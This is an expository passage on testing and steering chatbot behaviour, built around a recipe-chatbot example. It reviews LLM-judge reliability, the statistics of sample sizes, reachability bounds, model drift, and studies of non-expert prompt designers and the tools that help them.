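On these tasks, a strong judge agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. The results are worse when the wrong replies are plausible. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had judges score replies for how well they fit a personality. When the alternative showed the opposite trait, GPT-5.4 scored the right reply highest in 97% of cases. With two alternatives that showed different but not opposite traits, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness,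 it did so in only 45% to 47%. Changing the scale from five points to seven also changed judges' results noticeably.

Scoring a reply's purpose, its attitude to the other person, and its wording separately gave better results. With this method, an older Qwen model put the right reply first in 68% of the hard cases. But a tie counted as a failure, and judges that give whole numbers from 1 to 5 produce many ties. When a tie counted as half a success, the Qwen model's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank to 80.9% against 79.1%. That is still impressive for a much weaker model, and it suggests that the recipe chatbot's judge should answer a few narrow questions about warmth instead of giving warmth a single mark out of five.

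*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the more basic skill of identifying which of several characters is speaking. People were right 90.8% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. The test overstates the gap because the team had removed every case in which another model was fairly confident of the right answer. The models also date from mid-2025.

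Results also depend on the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict when it reassessed an item 86% of the time, while two different judges agreed only 76% of the time. Asking one judge repeatedly therefore reveals its random errors but not its consistent ones. When *ComplexIF* gave identical replies to three judges, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Judges are thus more trustworthy for deciding which of two prompts produces warmer replies than for certifying that 92% of replies are warm.

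High accuracy figures for judges often come from tests on easy cases. Canaverde and colleagues found that their candidate judges were right 91% to 95% of the time, but they had first discarded rules on which judges tended to disagree, such as "Write a creative response." They also used answers that a model had written specifically to obey or break the rule, whereas real replies include many more doubtful cases.

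### Fixed histories or live conversations

A builder who wants to test the twentieth reply needs nineteen earlier exchanges, and has to decide where they come from.

| Test | Earlier user messages | Earlier chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Static history | Written in advance | Written in advance |
| Scripted user | Written in advance | Written live by the chatbot |
| Simulated user | Written live by another model | Written live by the chatbot |
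| Real user | Written live by a person | Written live by the chatbot |

Static histories make tests repeatable. Two versions of the recipe chatbot can receive exactly the same prompt, so any consistent difference in their replies comes from the versions. Static histories also take less computation, since the chatbot writes one reply instead of twenty.

But a static history can't contain the mistakes that the chatbot being tested would have made. If it tends to slip into 90-word replies around turn 8 and then imitates them, a history full of 50-word replies will hide the problem. This could partly explain why two studies conflict. *ComplexIF* found no decline in rule-following between four and ten turns, whereas Canaverde and colleagues found a steady decline over 50. The number of turns is the obvious explanation, but the tests also differed in who wrote the earlier replies. In the first,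 a strong model had written them all in advance, while in the second each model had to continue from its own.

A scripted user fixes that, but its lines don't depend on what the chatbot says. If the chatbot asks "Is the oil hot yet?" and the next line in the script is "What's a whisk?", the conversation soon stops making sense. A simulated user can answer the question, and the builder can make it impatient, confused or chatty. But Doan and colleagues found that models are bad at imitating people who write briefly, so a simulated cook may write a full sentence where a real one with floury hands would type "done".

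Tests can also adapt, with each new message depending on how the chatbot has responded so far. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found many failures with adaptive tests where fixed tests found few or none. A high score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare. Builders need fixed conversation histories to compare versions of a chatbot, and live, adaptive conversations to find out what goes wrong.

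### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the recipe chatbot breaks a rule in 2% of its replies. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of 20 turns is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

If a chatbot complies with a control in 98% of its replies and failures are independent, about one user in three will see a failure in a 20-reply conversation. Reducing that to one user in twenty would require a failure rate of about 0.26% per reply. In practice failures cluster, so fewer conversations would contain a failure, but those that did would contain more of them.

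Now suppose the builder runs 59 whole conversations and sees no failure. If the true share of conversations with a failure were 5%, a run of 59 clean ones would have a probability of

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

That is just under one in twenty. The builder can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of conversations contain a failure, but not that the chatbot never fails. Claiming a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 conversations without a failure. A test planned to allow one failure would need 93 conversations to support the 5% claim.

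The claim depends on the conversations being independent and resembling those of real users. If all 59 conversations are about pancakes, they don't show how often the control fails when users ask about chicken. The builder also can't treat 59 conversations of 20 turns as 1,180 separate tests, because replies in the same conversation influence each other. If the judge detects only 80% of the conversations that contain a failure, 59 apparently clean ones support a limit of 6.25% instead of 5%.

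### Which replies a user can reach at all

A failure rate describes only what happened under the conditions of the test, so it doesn't settle whether a user who keeps asking for simpler language could ever get it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots.

To test a control, we can treat a dialogue as a process that starts from some opening $x_0$. The user supplies an input at each turn, and a measuring function assigns each reply a value, such as its formality from 0 to 1. The reachable set for an opening is the set of values that some sequence of inputs can produce by a given turn. A model is controllable over a range of values if the user can reach every value in the range from every opening.

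Nobody can try every input, so the method samples them. It divides the scale into $N$ bins and ignores any bin that the inputs hit with a probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ independent samples all miss one of the other bins is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance that they miss at least one of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the number of samples must be

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

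With one bin, this is the same calculation as for the clean conversations, so it gives 59 samples when $p$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. With ten bins, it gives 104.

All this covers a single opening. To test many, Cheng and colleagues settle for values that a user can reach from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of openings, and show that the number of openings to sample is

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

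where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other two at 0.05, $k$ is 57. The estimate for each opening must also be right, so each one needs more samples than before. With 180 per opening, the test takes about 10,000 dialogues for an overall confidence of roughly 90%.

The bounds require no knowledge of how the model works, but they need a measurement with a limited range and hold only for the chosen openings, inputs and measuring function. A value that never appears is rare under the inputs sampled, but a cleverer prompt might still produce it. If the measuring function is a classifier, as it was for formality, its errors affect the result.

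In the main experiment, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a given formality and told them after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

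A model that can reach every value may still miss the one requested. The models often overshot, even though the feedback contained both the target and the score of the last attempt. Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given no examples still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Gemma3-4B controlled the length of a string almost perfectly, so success with one attribute is no evidence about another. All these models are small, and a leading model would presumably do better. A useful small version of the experiment for the recipe chatbot is to ask for simpler language three times in a row and see whether the replies settle at a sensible level or become childish.

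### When the provider changes the model

A test result applies only to the model tested, and a hosted service may change its model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on detecting toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets. It counted each move from an older model to a newer one as an update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than 5%. The same update could lower accuracy with one prompt and raise it with another. One update lowered the simplest prompt's accuracy by 9.6% on one dataset, and many customers would have received it without notice because the provider changed the model without changing its name.

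Overall accuracy hid some failures. Even when it rose, the new model nearly always got something wrong that the old one had got right. In one dataset, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the total. Models are far more capable now, but the teams that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 still had this problem.

Small differences between two test runs may be due to chance, since the same prompt can produce different replies. With 300 independent replies per run and a true pass rate of 95%, the measured pass rates will differ by more than 3.5 percentage points about one time in twenty.

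### A test procedure for the recipe chatbot

1. **Turn each requirement into yes-or-no questions and set an acceptable failure rate for each.** One of the questions for warmth might be "Does it avoid blaming the user?"
2. **Let programs check what they can.** They check every reply for length, banned words and question marks, and every order form against the schema and the user's allergies.
3. **Test the judge before using it.** Two people label 200 replies for each remaining question, about half of them failures, which the builder may have to write on purpose. If the two often disagree, the question is too vague. Otherwise, their labels show how many good and bad replies the judge accepts, and so how to correct its scores.
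4. **Run a fixed set of static histories.** Fifty histories that stop at different turns, with six replies to each, give 300 replies. They should include a user who talks like a chef, an angry one, and one who mentioned a nut allergy in the first message.
5. **Run at least 59 full conversations with simulated users.** They should cover the real range of recipes and moods. For unsafe advice, where 5% is far too high a limit, 299 conversations of 30 replies would support a limit of 1%, but somebody who knows food safety would have to read about 9,000 replies.
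6. **Try to make it fail.** A tester, or a model playing one, adapts each message to the last reply. Every failure goes into the set of static histories.
7. **Watch some real beginners cook with it.** Ten people are too few to measure a rate, but enough to show whether anyone gets stuck at the stove.
8. **Rerun the tests whenever the provider changes the model.** The builder records the versions of the model, prompt and judge with each result. The static histories come first, and the results need comparing separately for each kind of user and question. The judge has to stay the same, or the builder has to score the old replies again with the new one. Because some changes come unannounced, the static set should also run on a schedule, perhaps every week.

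## When the person setting the controls is not an AI specialist

A cooking teacher probably knows better than a programmer how a beginner's first lesson should sound, but few cooking teachers can label training data or write a grammar. They can write instructions, so they control a chatbot through its prompt. They can change a prompt in a minute, but they need much longer to find out whether the change made the chatbot better, and research papers are little help with that.

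### Why a benchmark doesn't answer the designer's question

Papers on control usually report an average gain on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare methods. The cooking teacher has just added "Use short sentences" to the prompt of a single chatbot and needs to know whether that instruction improves it across all the conversations people will have with it. A method can gain five points on average over a thousand tasks and still make this chatbot worse. *Exploring The Design of Prompts For Applying GPT-3 based Chatbots* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2022) describes the designer's problem as judging how well the first one to five conversations represent the next 100 or 500.

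The teacher mostly can't use the other methods of control. Control codes require labeled text and a training run, weighted decoding requires access to the model's token scores, and a grammar or a word counter requires somebody to write code around the model. Even most of the professional teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed simply prompted a ready-made model.

The teacher could hand the job to a programmer, but then the programmer has to understand what the teacher wants. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 requests on a forum where people ask programmers to build bots for their online communities. The programmers often misunderstood the requests because they didn't know the community. Similarly, a programmer who has never taught cooking might well not realize that "simmer gently" needs explaining.

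### Ten people and a recipe chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people with no experience in prompt design spend about an hour each trying to improve a chatbot that talks someone through a recipe. The chatbot ran on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. Four of the ten were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers, and three had little or no programming experience, according to an interview with co-author Qian Yang in AI2050's *Community Perspective*. The participants worked in BotDesigner, a program the researchers had built for making chatbots from written instructions alone and for testing prompts systematically.

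All ten got at least some of the effects they wanted, but none used the systematic testing tool, and most declared success after a single good reply.

Choosing a prompt by trying different wordings until one gives a good reply is risky. Suppose a designer tries up to five wordings, each of which produces the desired reply 30% of the time, and stops at the first good reply. The chance of getting one within five tries is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, so the designer will probably settle on an instruction that fails 70% of the time. This method can also discard good instructions, since one that works 80% of the time fails its first trial one time in five.

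The participants also wrote to the model much as they would to a person, and they were polite. Yang told AI2050 that saying "be succinct" three times made short replies more likely, but that people were reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt rude, even after the researchers told them it helped. They also preferred instructions to examples, even after they had seen examples work.

"Do not say" instructions failed. They put the unwanted phrase into the prompt, and a model trained mostly to continue text may repeat it.

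The study has clear limits. Seven of the ten participants could program, so a group of cooking teachers might have struggled more. An hour is short, and someone who works on a chatbot for weeks may learn to test it. The study also had no comparison group that was required to test systematically, so it doesn't show how much such testing would have improved the chatbots. And text-davinci-002 is long obsolete. Repeating an instruction three times is probably a trick for old models, since current ones are much better at following instructions to leave something out. But stopping after one good reply is the designer's habit. If anything, a better model makes this habit more likely, because the first reply is more likely to be good.

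### Rerunning old conversations after each change

Programmers handle this problem with regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. *Conversation Regression Testing* (2023), from the same group, applies the idea to chatbots. The designer collects sample conversations with the original chatbot and marks the errors. BotDesigner then tracks which errors persist or disappear under each new prompt, and graphs the threads that the conversations share.

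The gain over an ordinary score is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the recipe chatbot's original prompt handles 26 of 40 saved conversations well, and the teacher tries two revisions:

| Outcome after the change | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| Still right | 26 | 20 |
| Fixed | 6 | 12 |
| Newly wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Still wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Right in total | 32 | 32 |

Both revisions raise the score from 65% to 80%, but revision B turns six good replies into bad ones. The teacher should read those six first and reject B if any of them is about raw chicken.

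The evidence that A helps is also stronger. Only the conversations that changed bear on that question. If a revision made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as six to none would then occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as twelve to six about 24% of the time. (Running the old prompt twice shows how many replies change by chance alone.)

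Saved conversations have the same limitation as other static histories, but they are still a far better test than one good reply. A pilot evaluation found both the technique and BotDesigner useful to chatbot designers. Yet the ten people in the other study had a systematic testing tool and did not use it, so offering one doesn't seem to be enough.

### Eighteen prompts and 945 users

Kumar and colleagues wrote 18 prompts themselves instead of watching a few designers write them. They then had 945 online workers talk to a GPT-3 chatbot that used these prompts. The chatbot spent five minutes helping each person manage their mood. Every prompt combined one of two identities (a coach or a friend), one of three aims (such as working through a problem step by step) and one of three descriptions of the chatbot's manner (such as "optimistic, flexible, and empathetic").

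This is a factorial design, which tests all the combinations at once. After the team removed people who gave the same answer to every question, 831 were left, or about 46 per prompt. But each identity appeared in half of the prompts, so the comparison of coach and friend had roughly 415 people on each side. Based on an estimate from the published spread of the ratings, the experiment would reliably have detected a difference of about 0.3 points between coach and friend in people's willingness to talk to the chatbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5. A difference between two individual prompts would have had to be about 0.8 points to be detected as reliably.

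The team found no differences in ratings between prompts or between the parts that made them up. Large effects are therefore unlikely, but small ones are possible. Ratings varied more between groups of users. People who had once sought professional help with their mental health rated their willingness to talk again at 3.65, compared with 2.88 for everyone else. A designer who tests two prompts on two different groups of friends could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the prompts.

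The transcripts contained problems that did not show up in the average ratings. When one user asked for tips on improving their mood, the chatbot recited its own instructions, including the promise of attention "with no expectation of reciprocity". Another user was bored and wanted something to do. The chatbot kept suggesting a walk, a phone call or a new hobby, even though the user pointed out several times that it was repeating itself. The user finally told it that it wasn't the right person to talk to. The chatbot's instructions were to generate solutions and help select the best one, and it did little else.

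The ten designers read replies but did no counting. The experiment produced good counts, but someone still had to read the conversations to see what to fix. It also required 945 paid participants, and a cooking teacher could not recruit that many to test each new sentence in a prompt.

### Tools that write the prompt

Current models carry out most plain requests, so designers need fewer tricks, but they still have to know what to ask for. Several newer tools help by interviewing the designer. *Promptor* (Shen, Dudley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, in which GPT-4 asks about the goal, the users and any restrictions, drafts a prompt, tries it out with the designer and revises it. In a test with 24 people, half used the tool and half wrote their own prompts, for three tasks in which a model predicts what someone wants to type. The tool's prompts produced outputs that scored 35%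 higher for similarity and 22% higher for coherence.

To its credit, this test evaluated the outputs rather than the designers' opinions. However, GPT-4 both helped write one group's prompts and judged the results, so it may have favored its own style. Predicting a sentence is also much narrower than holding a conversation.

Cao, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Conversational Design in HRI*, tested a similar idea on talking robots. While developing their tool, they had two people talk to a robot and asked what they thought of it. The two gave answers like "good" and "helpful", which were no basis for changing a prompt. When the researchers gave them printed transcripts and colored pens, they pointed to particular phrases. One marked the robot's sympathy for someone feeling unwell as both likable and necessary, because it built rapport.

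The finished tool, ACE, works in three stages. First, a voice assistant interviews the designer and drafts the prompt. Next, the designer talks to the robot, then highlights parts of the transcript with labels such as "liked", "wordy" or "confusing". Finally, a language model turns the highlights into suggestions and then a revised prompt, and the designer can edit both.

Nineteen people, most of whom had seldom or never designed prompts, each wrote one for a museum robot that tells children aged four to six about space. Nine used ACE, and ten used a plain editor with a history of earlier versions. Both groups took about 40 minutes. Then 20 other people talked for five minutes each to one robot from each group:

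| Measure | Plain editor | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's rating of the conversation (0–5) | 3.67 | 4.19 |
| Chosen for the museum | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Designers' satisfaction with their own prompt | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the preference for ACE was not, although it pointed the same way. Ratings of the plain-editor robots also varied more, so ACE may have helped mainly by preventing poor prompts. The raters were adults judging what would suit small children. Only nine prompts came from ACE, so one or two very good ones could account for much of the difference.

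The researchers also scored ACE's prompts as clearer and more specific, but this is weaker evidence because some points were for stating the task, the robot's role and the desired style, which the voice assistant asks about. The prompts also contained more examples, which the ten designers in 2023 had avoided. One designer noticed that as the prompt gained detail and examples, the robot came closer to what they had in mind but seemed less varied and creative.

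On this evidence, ACE probably improved the robots without making the designers any more confident. The people who used the plain editor were just as satisfied with their prompts, though others rated those prompts lower. A designer's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a chatbot, and a study that measures only satisfaction is a poor way to evaluate a design tool.

### Tools that write the tests

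Botender, a system that Kuo and colleagues built, writes test cases for the designer. It is for communities on Discord, a chat service organized into separate servers. Members write a trigger and an action in plain English, such as "when someone asks where the lab is, give the room number". Others can edit, discuss and vote on the proposal before the bot starts using it.

The software checks each proposal for three common mistakes: vague wording, wording that is too narrow, and instructions that could unintentionally harm the community. One language model finds a suspicious phrase, and another writes a message to expose the problem. The bot answers the message, and a third model checks whether the answer shows the problem. The software then picks five cases for people to read.

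The recipe chatbot's teacher might write, "Praise the user after every step." Most people reading this imagine a user who has just chopped an onion. A case designed to expose the problem with this instruction would have the chatbot answer "Great job!" to a user who writes, "Done, but I cut my finger."

The researchers had 90 online raters evaluate the cases. Each rater read one of nine prompts, along with five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases for that prompt. On average, raters agreed more strongly that Botender's cases revealed ways to improve the instructions (4.1 against 3.5 for the ordinary cases, which mostly showed the bot working as intended). Most also preferred Botender's set for this purpose.

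Thirty-one members of six Discord servers used the system for five days. They deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which the software had written. They justified 59% of their edits to proposals with a specific case and 37% with a general concern. One group became hesitant about a joke "gaslighting" bot after reading its replies, which dismissed people's feelings.

That contrasts sharply with the ten people who never opened a testing tool, probably because nobody here had to think up a test. But the comparison is loose, because the members received $100 each and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, while the 2023 participants had an hour.

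The study shows that generated test cases get people to test and revise their bots, which could plausibly improve them, but it doesn't show whether the bots got better. The members agreed that their bot suited their community (6.1 out of 7), and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender, but nobody compared the bots with ones that the same people had made without the test cases. The bots also handled only one message at a time, so the cases couldn't expose problems that develop over a conversation.

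### Buttons instead of wording

The practitioners in the 2023 survey wanted buttons and menus for objective rules. Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, had a language model generate these controls. When a user asks for an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, the software displays choices that suit the request, such as the level of detail or the parts to focus on. Each choice adds text to the prompt, and the reply changes immediately.

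Sixteen people tried both these generated controls and a fixed set that was the same for every request. They used them to get explanations of formulas, program code and short texts, and to learn new skills. All the ratings are their own, from 1 to 7:

| Statement or question | Fixed controls | Generated controls | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls were effective | 5.81 | 6.44 | Yes |
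| I needed more control | 4.44 | 2.75 | Yes |
| The controls helped me understand the concepts | 5.88 | 6.44 | No |
| How well did you do? (1 is perfect) | 2.50 | 2.19 | No |

The generated controls clearly made people feel more in control. The study provides no evidence that they produced better explanations, because nobody else rated them or tested what the participants had learned. With 16 people, it could also have missed a moderate improvement. It had no group using ordinary chat, so it can't show that either set of buttons is better than typing. The participants were also steering replies for themselves, which is easier than setting controls for strangers.

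The most useful result for a chatbot's designer is that the buttons often had unexpected effects. Changing the level of expertise also changed the number of examples, and changing the length affected which software the model recommended. One participant saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they allowed longer replies, and concluded that some options cancel out others. Researchers measured the same side effects with control codes and with written requests for a style, and putting a button in front of the request doesn't remove them. A button may even hide them, because a control marked "length" looks as if it changes only length.

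### When the designers are researchers

Experts have some of the same trouble. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built chatbots to talk with Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as abusive. They ran the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One chatbot was supposed to tell stories, another was supposed to appeal to the community's rules, and a third had no particular strategy. Before launch, team members played difficult users without knowing which chatbot they were talking to. The most common failure was that the chatbots behaved too much alike, so the team rewrote the prompts to emphasize each strategy more strongly.

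This test is simple enough for a cooking teacher to copy. Suppose the teacher has written three versions of the recipe chatbot, one brisk, one warm and one playful. A friend has 12 short chats, each with a version picked at random, and guesses which version it was. Someone who couldn't tell the versions apart would get eight or more right only about 2% of the time. If the friend gets four or five right, the wording about tone probably has very little effect.

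The blind test did not prevent a second problem, which became clear once real users arrived. Many found the chatbots condescending, and conversations kept returning to the removed comment and became defensive. The team then wrote a second set of prompts with a more casual tone and more general questions about how people behave online:

| Measure | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
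| Conversations in which the user reflected on their behavior | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility from the user | 29% | 11% |

The conversations were much better, but the new prompts may not account for all of the improvement. The team had also changed the chatbot's opening message and the invitation, which no longer mentioned the removed comment. The share of people who accepted fell by more than half, and those who did accept may have been easier to talk to. To measure the effect of a new prompt, a designer has to keep everything else the same. If similar shares of those who accepted went on to chat before and after the changes, the number of reflective conversations per invitation rose by only about a third.

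The redesign also failed to achieve the chatbots' purpose, because better conversation was not enough to change people's later behavior. Across both designs, 893 people took part, including control groups that agreed to participate but had no chat. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference in abusive behavior between people who had talked to a chatbot and those who hadn't. For the recipe chatbot, the corresponding measure is whether the beginner ends up with an edible dinner, and ratings of warmth or clarity can't replace it.

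### A control panel for the cooking teacher

None of these studies repeated the 2023 experiment with a current model or tested a complete set of controls for someone in the teacher's position. But their results suggest how a programmer could divide the work on the recipe chatbot.

The teacher's screen should distinguish settings that the software enforces from requests that the model may or may not follow. Designers can't tell the two apart without help. Some designers in Cao and colleagues' study told their robot how fast to speak, although the prompt had no influence on the speech software. Others asked for a new fact after every five seconds of silence, although the model received only a transcript. In Botender, one participant gave a reply a thumbs-down and expected the bot to learn from it, but the vote was only shown to the other members.

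| Control on the screen | What it does | What the teacher should see beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A box for the maximum number of words | A program rejects longer drafts | "Enforced" |
| A list of banned words | A program rejects drafts that contain them | "Enforced" |
| A slider for how often to ask a question | The software makes a random draw before each reply | The rate over the last few hundred replies |
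| A text field for tone and vocabulary | The text goes into the prompt | "Requested", with the latest measured rate |
| Highlighting in transcripts | A model suggests a change to the prompt | The suggested wording, to accept or edit |

When the teacher changes anything, the software should automatically rerun the saved conversations and show which replies got better or worse, with the worse ones first. It should also add a few new cases written to expose problems with the new wording. The teacher is well qualified to judge the replies, since deciding whether "Great job!" is the right answer to a cut finger takes no knowledge of language models.

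Before a large change goes live, some people other than the teacher should cook with the old and new versions of the chatbot without knowing which is which. Even a few testers can notice things that the person who wrote the prompt no longer sees.
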